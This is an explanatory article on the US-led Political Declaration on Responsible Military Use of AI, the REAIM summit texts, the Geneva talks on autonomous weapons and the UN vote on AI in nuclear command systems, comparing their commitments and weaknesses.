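# The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and the REAIM Summits

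## Why governments turned to voluntary rules, and the first summit in The Hague

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding text that the United States drafted in 2023 on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). It is one of four such texts. The other three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began the same year: the Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, February 2026). REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) refers back to both earlier summit texts. The Political Declaration has its own list of endorsing states, although US officials launched its first version at the Hague summit. Governments that endorse any of the four texts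 support it publicly but take on no legal duty.

### What military AI covers, and what the law already requires

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, get most of the public attention. But armed forces also use AI for many other purposes, including communications, intelligence, logistics, planning, surveillance and training, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law.

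Some of these, such as software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox, raise few legal questions. Decision-support systems are harder to classify. They analyse data and recommend actions, such as targets, to a person who then decides, so they are not autonomous weapons. But people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. An officer with a long list of suggested targets and little time may approve what the software has in effect chosen. US officials stress that better analysis can also help commanders avoid unintended attacks and reduce civilian casualties. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one follows depends heavily on testing, training and time pressure.

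International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to military uses of AI. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions to spare civilians. They may not launch an attack they expect to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough. Supporters of new rules reply that these duties fall on states and people, and that it is unclear who is responsible for an unlawful attack when a machine picked the target.

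A treaty would settle such questions for the states that ratify it. A state that broke it would violate international law, and other parties could hold it to account. Breaking a non-binding text has political consequences at most, but governments can agree on one quickly, without ratification by their parliaments, and can extend it to activities on which they would never accept legal limits. The choice of form is so contentious partly because, as the American Society of International Law article points out, a voluntary approach implies that existing law regulates military AI adequately, which those who want a treaty dispute.

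### The slower route to a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In 2016 its parties set up a group of governmental experts, which drafted a set of guiding principles that the parties endorsed in 2019. The group's work then largely stalled. By 2023 it had not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, or on whether to aim for a binding instrument. A clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, but the group decides by consensus, so any state could block one.

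Its mandate is also narrow. It covers lethal autonomous weapons but leaves out most intelligence, planning and decision-support software, so a government worried about AI-generated target lists had no obvious place in Geneva to raise the matter.

The group has since made more progress. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and the Netherlands, as chair, developed a draft from 2024 onward. Support for opening negotiations based on that draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

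The report includes an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, in outline a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), observed that earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Without that requirement, a sensor or a piece of analytical software might count as part of a weapon system only because it could feed data into an attack, and states might then have to review it under Article 36. Sari doubted that the drafters had clearly intended this. If the reading is right, the narrow Geneva talks may cover more of military AI than their mandate suggests.

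The report went to the convention's review conference in November 2026, where seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that around 100 countries favoured legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop rules within two years, but it did not decide whether those rules would be legally binding.

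The drafting history shows how the consensus rule produces such results. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the drafts through the final night. Løvold belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and the commentary is partisan, but it gives a specific sequence of drafts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The majority had already given up any promise that the instrument would be a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

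The Swiss chair of the conference called the outcome a significant achievement, and the talks at least have an agreed report to start from. But ABC News noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that any of the convention's 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one in another forum. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at standalone conferences, and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly. But those treaties bind only the states that join them, and the United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three.

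Voluntary texts avoid this problem, though they are not legally binding. The large military powers can take part, and no single government can veto the outcome, because a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it.

### The Hague summit

By February 2023, nearly nine years of talks in Geneva had produced little, and the expert group's report was still more than three years away. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February, with South Korea as co-host. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2023) traced the initiative to concern that norms on the military use of AI were urgently needed.

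The hosts also wanted to use the technology. Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch defence minister, said that AI was crucial to the armed forces of the future and would allow faster and better-informed decisions. This matched the "responsible AI" approach of the US Department of Defense, which had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and of NATO, which adopted similar ones in 2021. That approach aims to make military AI safer and lawful to use rather than ban it. Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, described it at the summit as "responsible speed". South Korea took a similar position in Geneva, where in May 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons that drew on existing humanitarian law.

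Some 2,000 people attended the summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). They came from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society, and the programme included an academic forum and a hall for companies to show their products. This broad attendance was a deliberate departure from the diplomatic talks in Geneva. Civilian developers do most of the work on AI, so a meeting of diplomats alone would have left out many of the people who build the systems.

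Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) argues that the summit's main contribution was widening the international discussion from lethal autonomous weapons to military AI in general.

### What the Call to Action asks for

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has a short preamble and 25 numbered points. The first sixteen mostly record shared views. Governments acknowledge that they cannot fully anticipate the effects of military AI. In point 8, they also recognise that adopting AI too slowly may put a state at a military disadvantage, while adopting it without enough research and testing may cause inadvertent harm.

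A few of these opening points go further and set a standard of conduct:

- **Responsibility (point 6).** Endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use AI.
- **Data (point 10).** Militaries should collect, use, share and delete data for AI systems in line with international law, and should have data protection and quality controls from the early design phase.
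- **Oversight (point 12).** Safeguards and human oversight are important, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities".
- **Training (point 13).** Personnel who use AI should sufficiently understand how the systems behave, including the consequences of biased data.

Point 6 comes closest to a promise about the use of force, but it is weaker than it may look because responsibility does not require control. A commander can be accountable for a strike even if software selected the target and nobody examined the selection. Point 12 comes closer to addressing automation bias, but it does not specify how much oversight is enough.

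The requests proper come under the heading "Our call to action", in points 17 to 25.

| Point | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Everyone involved | Contribute to international security and stability in accordance with international law; endorsers commit to continuing the dialogue |
| 18 | States | Build knowledge through research and training, share good practices, and involve companies, civil society and academia |
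| 19 | States | Develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI |
| 20 | States, academia, civil society, industry | No request; endorsers welcome initiatives that promote responsible use |
| 21 | Academia and think tanks | Endorsers support more research, especially on how people and machines work together |
| 22 | Academia and think tanks | Propose methods and practical solutions |
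| 23 | Companies | Promote responsible use and share good practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy |
| 24 | Everyone involved | Hold discussions across disciplines on best practices |
| 25 | Everyone involved | Join the Call to Action |

Of these, point 19 is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it only requires seeing whether a state has published a framework. But the Call to Action sets no deadline or minimum content for a framework, and it does not require states to report. A government could meet the request with a two-page statement of principles, or ignore it with little consequence.

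### Who endorsed it

Fifty-seven governments agreed to the Call to Action, including the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. China, however, recommended working through the United Nations, Reuters reported in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were not on the list. A text of this kind can evidently fail to attract governments on either side of the treaty debate. Just Security counted South Africa among the states that wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons completely, and Brazil has been a leading advocate of treaty negotiations, while Israel has opposed binding rules.

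The figure of 57 is the better one to use, although other sources give different totals. RSIS wrote of "over 50 states", which is consistent with 57. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported "more than 60 countries" as the summit closed, and several outlets used a similar figure. This is most likely because the official list, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), is dated 21 February, five days after the summit, so reporters did not have it on the day. Some may also have confused attendance with endorsement. TechSpot put attendance at over 60 countries and wrote that all of them except Israel had signed, whereas Courthouse News reported that twenty attending nations had not signed by the closing day, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

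### The immediate criticism

Human rights experts and academics immediately objected that the Call to Action was not legally binding. They also told Reuters that it failed to address AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that could kill without human intervention, or the risk of AI escalating a conflict.

The wording of the Call to Action largely supports the critics. It does not contain the terms "weapon" or "international humanitarian law", although it refers several times to international law in general. The critics were slightly too harsh on escalation, since the preamble names it as a concern, but the 25 points contain no request for action on it.

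The argument for such a general text is that rivals can all accept it and will then keep talking. Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, came close to this argument when he said that the summit had established the urgency of the subject and that "we now need to take further steps". As next steps, the hosts announced an independent Global Commission, whose tasks included clarifying how to define AI in the military domain, and South Korea said it would hold a second summit.

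This defence of the Hague text is only partly convincing. Keeping the United States and China in the same process had some value, but Russia did not take part, and the states most committed to a treaty had little reason to see the summit as a substitute for one. On 23 and 24 February, a week after the summit closed, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

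## The US-led Political Declaration

On 16 February 2023, the last day of the Hague summit, the United States released its own text on military AI, separate from the Call to Action. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, said the release probably surprised the summit's organisers. The contents were more predictable, because most came from existing Pentagon and NATO policies.

### Origins in Pentagon and NATO policy

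Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. All five ideas reappear in the Declaration. For example, traceability appears as a call for auditable methods and documentation, and governability as a call for a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly.

The drafters borrowed the Declaration's wording on bias directly from earlier documents. The Pentagon had promised "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias, and NATO had promised "proactive steps" in its 2021 principles. The February 2023 version of the Declaration used "deliberate", and the November version used "proactive". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, trace this and other phrases to their sources. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons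 policy, helped to develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not. They wrote to promote the text, which makes their remarks about its limits more credible.

The other main source is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but considered it an inadequate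 response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

### From twelve points to ten measures

No other state publicly signed the February version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. The United States revised the text and relaunched it in November 2023 with the support of other governments. The drafters reduced the twelve points to ten by dropping a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons and moving a promise of further talks into a separate list of commitments. A comparison with the February points in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* shows that they also changed much of the remaining text.

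| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise appropriate care |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them |
| Audits | Methods, data and documentation are auditable | They are auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
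| Shutting systems down | States design systems so that people can deactivate them | States adopt appropriate safeguards, of which deactivation is one example |
| Exports | States discuss how the practices apply to exports | No mention |
| Training | Personnel understand what systems can and cannot do | The same, and training should reduce automation bias |
| Protecting civilians | No separate request | States consider how AI could improve it |

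The last two changes strengthened the text, but the others mostly weakened it. The loss of the phrase on human judgment matters most because that phrase was the closest the February version came to a standard for the use of force. Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion. The November text still refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control" and calls for training so that personnel can make informed judgments about using a system. Neither passage specifies how much human judgment an attack requires.

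According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the lost phrase has no agreed definition, and US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. But even a vague standard lets critics ask a government what level it considers appropriate, and why.

### What the measures ask of states

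The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures, labeled A to J. Under measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. The other nine fall into the three groups that the endorsing states later used to divide their work.

**Oversight (B, C and D).** States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their use of military AI complies with international law, particularly international humanitarian law (B). Steene and Jenks note that training or a system for reporting violations could also count. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications (C). Measure C does not cover use, which Steene and Jenks say other measures address. A general might therefore have to approve a targeting system before it enters service, but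 measure C would not require anyone senior to examine how units later used it in a war. States should also minimise unintended bias (D). The word "unintended" allows deliberate preferences, such as promotion software that favours officers who speak foreign languages.

Measures E, F and G concern accountability. Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care (E), and people who use or approve the use of AI should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias (G). Under measure F, defence personnel should be able to understand and audit how developers built a system and what data they used. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that this does not require access for anyone outside the state's own defence establishment, so the measure gives no role to parliamentary committees, allied governments or journalists.

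**Assurance (H, I and J).** Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H). In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a department official, said this is meant to keep governments from buying an AI application and then using it for something its designers never intended. States should test systems rigorously within those uses and throughout their life cycles, and monitor systems that keep learning (I). States should also put safeguards against failure in place, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a system (J).

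Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides for itself what that means. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, arguing that testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. The flexibility is reasonable for a text that covers both payroll software and missiles, but it also makes a breach very hard to establish.

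The Declaration then lists six things that endorsing states "will" do, a firmer verb than the "should" of the measures. They will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation;
- support other efforts to ensure responsible and lawful use;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote the measures, refine them and add new ones where they see fit;
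- encourage other countries to take them up, without prejudice to talks in other forums.

Only the promise to release information would help outsiders check whether governments are keeping the others. It has no deadline, and governments do not have to publish anything in a particular form.

### Who endorsed it

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the new version. By the middle of the month, 46 states had endorsed it, including the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gave the total as 47 on 22 November. Horowitz gave it as 51 in early January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible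 AI’ declaration* (2024). The total reached 54 in March, and Dean gave the same number in May.

More than half of the endorsers are European, and by January 2024 they included every member of the European Union. The November list also included countries that are not US treaty allies, such as Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore. Austria's endorsement is notable because the country is also among the leading supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

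China and Russia did not join the Declaration. China had agreed to the Call to Action only nine months earlier, and analysts told the South China Morning Post that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were also missing from the November list, and none of them had agreed to the Call to Action.

### The 2024 meeting and the public record

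Endorsing states held their first plenary at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting, reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part. Forty-six of those countries had endorsed the Declaration and the other fourteen attended as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

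The participants set up three working groups for the following year. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, and Austria alone led the group on oversight. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, so that the Declaration would be more than "a piece of paper".

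The discussions took place in private. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, regarded this as an advantage over the REAIM summits, since governments could talk frankly about problems they were having. But the privacy also means that outsiders learn little. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands briefed the plenary on how they were developing policies to implement the measures, but the published accounts of the meeting do not describe those policies.

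The most concrete public material comes from the United States. In November 2023 the Pentagon published its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online set of resources to help officials apply its principles to particular projects. Pentagon staff also demonstrated the toolkit at the plenary. It shows how an official might assess a system, but not whether any system has passed or failed.

A second plenary was due in 2025, but there appears to be no public record that it took place.

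### The Declaration under the Trump administration

Since January 2025, the US government does not appear to have publicly reaffirmed the Declaration or withdrawn from it. The text has no withdrawal procedure, so an endorser can abandon it by doing nothing.

The closest thing to an official position is a statement that the United States (2025) prepared for a UN disarmament debate on 27 October 2025. In it, the United States claims that it continues to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", but calls efforts to control AI through the United Nations or other global bodies "counterproductive". In February 2026, it declined to endorse the third REAIM text. The administration has evidently kept the language of responsible use but lost interest in agreeing on it with others, and the Declaration is probably best described as dormant.

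On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum does not mention the Declaration or international humanitarian law, but it requires AI systems to comply with applicable laws.

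Parts of the memorandum nonetheless overlap with the Declaration's ten measures. Agencies must test and validate AI systems, train the relevant personnel, and ensure that they can monitor a system and take corrective action. These requirements correspond roughly to measures I, G and J. The two documents treat bias quite differently. Measure D concerns unintended bias, which Steene and Jenks take to include bias by race, sex or religion, whereas the memorandum prohibits the use of AI to "embed ideological bias". The privacy group EPIC objected more broadly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calling the memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights lip service.

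The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. No updated directive appears to have been published by early December. The update will matter outside the United States, because Steene and Jenks use the directive's two-stage review as their example of how a state can carry out measure C. If the Pentagon loosened that review, the Declaration would lose its best-known model of senior oversight.

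Even the current directive is looser than officials sometimes suggest. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive also sets out how fully autonomous weapons can be approved. As Just Security notes, the requirement for appropriate human judgment does not mean that an operator must be in constant control.

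### Checking a system that recommends targets

Steene and Jenks confirm that the Declaration covers decision-support systems. For example, an army whose government has endorsed it might use software that combines drone video, intercepted calls and a database of known military sites to rank buildings as possible targets, with an officer approving or rejecting each one. Directive 3000.09 is less clear about such software because it concerns weapon systems, and according to Just Security, the Pentagon's definitions probably don't settle how to classify AI that proposes courses of action.

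| Measure | What the army should do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| B: law | Take steps, such as a legal review, to ensure lawful use | Whether the army has a published review policy |
| G: training | Teach officers the software's limits and the risk of automation bias | A course outline, if the army releases one |
| I: testing | Test the software for this use, throughout its life cycle | Perhaps a statement that testing took place |
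| J: safeguards | Detect unintended consequences and be able to switch the software off | Very little until a strike goes wrong |

Only the army has the information needed to judge whether its training and testing worked. For training, that includes how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. An officer who approves 99 of every 100 targets after a few seconds' thought may have passed the course with high marks. Similarly, the software may have performed well in trials with a current database but been used in war with one that nobody had updated for years, so the date of the last update could matter more than the original test score.

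Governments can legitimately keep such details secret because an enemy could use them. But the Pentagon has also been reluctant to release much less sensitive facts. After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported.

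### The strike on the school in Minab

This became a practical question when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. As of 26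 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Each of the reported causes has a counterpart in the Declaration. Measure G is meant to reduce excessive reliance on AI, and ignoring a warning may show a lack of the care that measure E requires. Outdated intelligence fits less well, because the measures cover how states build and test systems and do not specifically include keeping operational data current. A state could argue that its software worked as designed on bad information, and people working from the same old records without AI might have chosen the same building.

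Nobody outside the US government can therefore use the Declaration to establish whether the United States kept its commitments at Minab. The text does not provide for an investigation, a complaint by another endorser or a report after an incident. It does suggest some specific questions to ask, such as what training the people who approved the strike had received and whether anyone had tested the system at that pace. The United States promised in 2023 to release appropriate information about implementation. If that promise is meaningful, it should cover the answers once the Pentagon has finished its inquiry.

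International humanitarian law applies to the strike regardless, whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

### Voluntary norms or a treaty

Supporters of a treaty disliked the Declaration from the start. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to derail work towards a treaty. They worry that a voluntary text lets governments appear to act while keeping every option open, which reduces the pressure to negotiate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder. It called the text a positive signal but inadequate to the risks of autonomous weapons.

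The case for the Declaration is mainly practical, since armed forces are more likely to adopt rules on testing, training and documentation that resemble their existing procedures than to accept a prohibition that their governments reject. Dean described the measures as "meta rules" that can apply to any military use of AI, including logistics and intelligence. CNAS saw the Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, but wanted the United States to bring in more of its military allies.

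The record since 2023 does not support the strongest form of the campaigners' charge. Washington opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons long before it drafted the Declaration, and support for treaty talks has grown since. Austria, at least, endorsed voluntary measures while still working for a treaty. It led one of the Declaration's working groups and also joined the 2026 proposal to open negotiations in Geneva.

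There is little evidence for the practical case either. The United States had most of these policies before it wrote the Declaration, so its own conduct is weak evidence of whether the text changes behaviour. Better evidence would be an endorser that introduced a legal review or a training course because of the Declaration, but the public accounts of the 2024 plenary do not identify one. The process also relied on the United States to convene it, which left it vulnerable to a change of government in Washington.

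A treaty would legally bind later governments unless they formally withdrew. It would not automatically solve verification, because inspectors cannot count targeting software as they count missiles. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons also might not have covered Maven, if a person approved each target. The Declaration does cover such software, which is its clearest advantage over the talks in Geneva.

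The Declaration does not oblige states to explain what happened after a strike goes wrong. The endorsing states could add this duty without a treaty, since they have already agreed that they may establish further measures. A sensible first step would be to require states to publish the main findings of an inquiry, with sensitive details removed.

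## The Seoul summit and China's position

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries held the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. It drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

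South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint for Action, four more than had agreed to the Call to Action. Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that roughly 30 other governments sent a representative but did not back the text. China was one of them, although it had agreed to the Call to Action the year before. India and Israel also attended without endorsing, and the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

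The United States and Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint. Ukraine was already deploying AI-enabled drones against Russia, so its government evidently did not expect the Blueprint to hinder their use.

### What the Blueprint adds to the Call to Action

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has a preamble and 20 points under three headings. Points 1 to 6 cover the effects of AI on international peace and security, points 7 to 12 cover how to implement responsible AI, and points 13 to 20 cover future governance.

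Several passages in the Blueprint fill gaps that critics had found in the Call to Action. The Blueprint uses the terms "weapon" and "international humanitarian law", which do not appear in the Call to Action. Point 4 lists military uses that could deserve particular attention from policymakers, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations. Mentioning decision-support systems is useful because the Geneva talks mostly leave them out. Point 3 covers the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict.

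The Call to Action said only that humans should remain responsible and accountable. Point 9 of the Blueprint repeats this and adds that "appropriate human involvement" is necessary in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". This is an advance on the Call to Action, although each state still decides what involvement is appropriate. The provision also revives an idea that the United States had cut from the Political Declaration ten months earlier.

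The same point says that personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what an AI system produces. Oddly, the Blueprint asks for trust without mentioning automation bias, the tendency to trust such systems too much. The Political Declaration does mention it, which makes it more helpful to an officer working through a long list of suggested targets.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make, but the text is less specific than that. According to the preamble, states and others need to identify, assess and address the risks of military AI, and point 10 lists testing, evaluation and verification among the subjects for further discussion. Neither passage specifies who should carry out an assessment, at what stage or against what standard.

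Point 5 calls for preventing states and non-state actors, including terrorist groups, from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. It also contains the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Point 6 supports controls to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors", if they do not undermine fair access to AI for other purposes. Countries worried about export restrictions would have wanted that condition.

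The Blueprint is weaker on data than the Call to Action, which set a standard for military data controls. Point 17 of the Blueprint only acknowledges that data governance needs further discussion.

### What states promise and what they only recognise

Most of the 20 points open with a verb such as "affirm", "recognize" or "stress". Only three open with "commit":

- **Point 10:** to hold further discussions on measures such as testing protocols, national oversight, training and clear lines of accountability.
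- **Point 16:** to strengthen international cooperation on capacity-building, which in practice means helping countries with less expertise to catch up.
- **Point 20:** to continue global and regional dialogue.

A government could keep all three promises by attending meetings and running a training course. Point 11, the next strongest, encourages states to develop effective legal review procedures, confidence-building measures and ways of reducing risk, and to exchange good practices. Point 8 stresses the importance of national strategies and policies, much as the Call to Action did, and adds legislation "as appropriate".

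Endorsers of the Blueprint only "acknowledge" the passages on human involvement and accountability, which matter most for the use of force. Point 12 also states that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development. Brekelmans called the Blueprint a move from shared understanding "towards action". It is more specific than the Hague text about what action might involve, but it does not oblige anyone to act or to report on whether they have.

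### The sentence on nuclear weapons

The nuclear sentence in point 5 came almost word for word from the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration. The United States removed it from the Declaration that November. It returned in Seoul, but the Pathways to Action omitted it again in 2026. The wording in two other texts from the period differs more than it first appears to.

| Date | Text | What people should control | Support |
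|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | United States only |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, second version | No mention | 46 states by mid-November |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | As in February 2023 | 61 states, including the United States but not China |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China |
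| December 2025 | General Assembly Resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action | No mention | 35 states, without the United States or China |

The word "informing" in the US and Blueprint wording matters because leaders decide whether to launch based on information from sensors, analysts and communications networks. If software that sorts radar data reported an incoming missile that did not exist, a president who ordered a launch would have made the decision, but based on information that no person may have checked. The Blueprint covers the sorting of that data if it is critical to the decision, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself.

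The United States does not appear to have explained publicly why it dropped the sentence in 2023, possibly because almost none of the states it hoped to attract have nuclear weapons, so the sentence would not have committed them to anything. In Seoul, the drafters added that the sentence was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, presumably to reassure governments that do not want to treat nuclear arsenals as permanent. The omission in 2026 has no obvious public explanation either. The drafters may have hoped to win over China or keep the United States, but neither country endorsed the 2026 text.

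### The vote on Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems will not on its own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding.

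The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the votes against came from six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel) and from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, Pakistan and India, abstained.

Some states that voted against the resolution nevertheless accept the principle of human control. France, also on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It then restated the three governments' "long-standing commitment" to human control, in nearly the same words as the Blueprint. RSIS wrote in January 2026 that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had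 done so among themselves. Pakistan argued that the text overlooked AI risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and disclose information about them.

States without nuclear weapons shared the objection about benefits, so it was not simply a pretext. The United Nations' transcript of the debate, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also had doubts about a paragraph on malfunctions and intrusions, which it thought seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to accommodate nuclear-weapon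 states that "still elected to turn their back".

The nuclear powers may have found the request to publish policies harder to accept than the principle. RSIS notes that they are consistently reluctant to disclose details of their command systems, and interprets their opposition as an attempt to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

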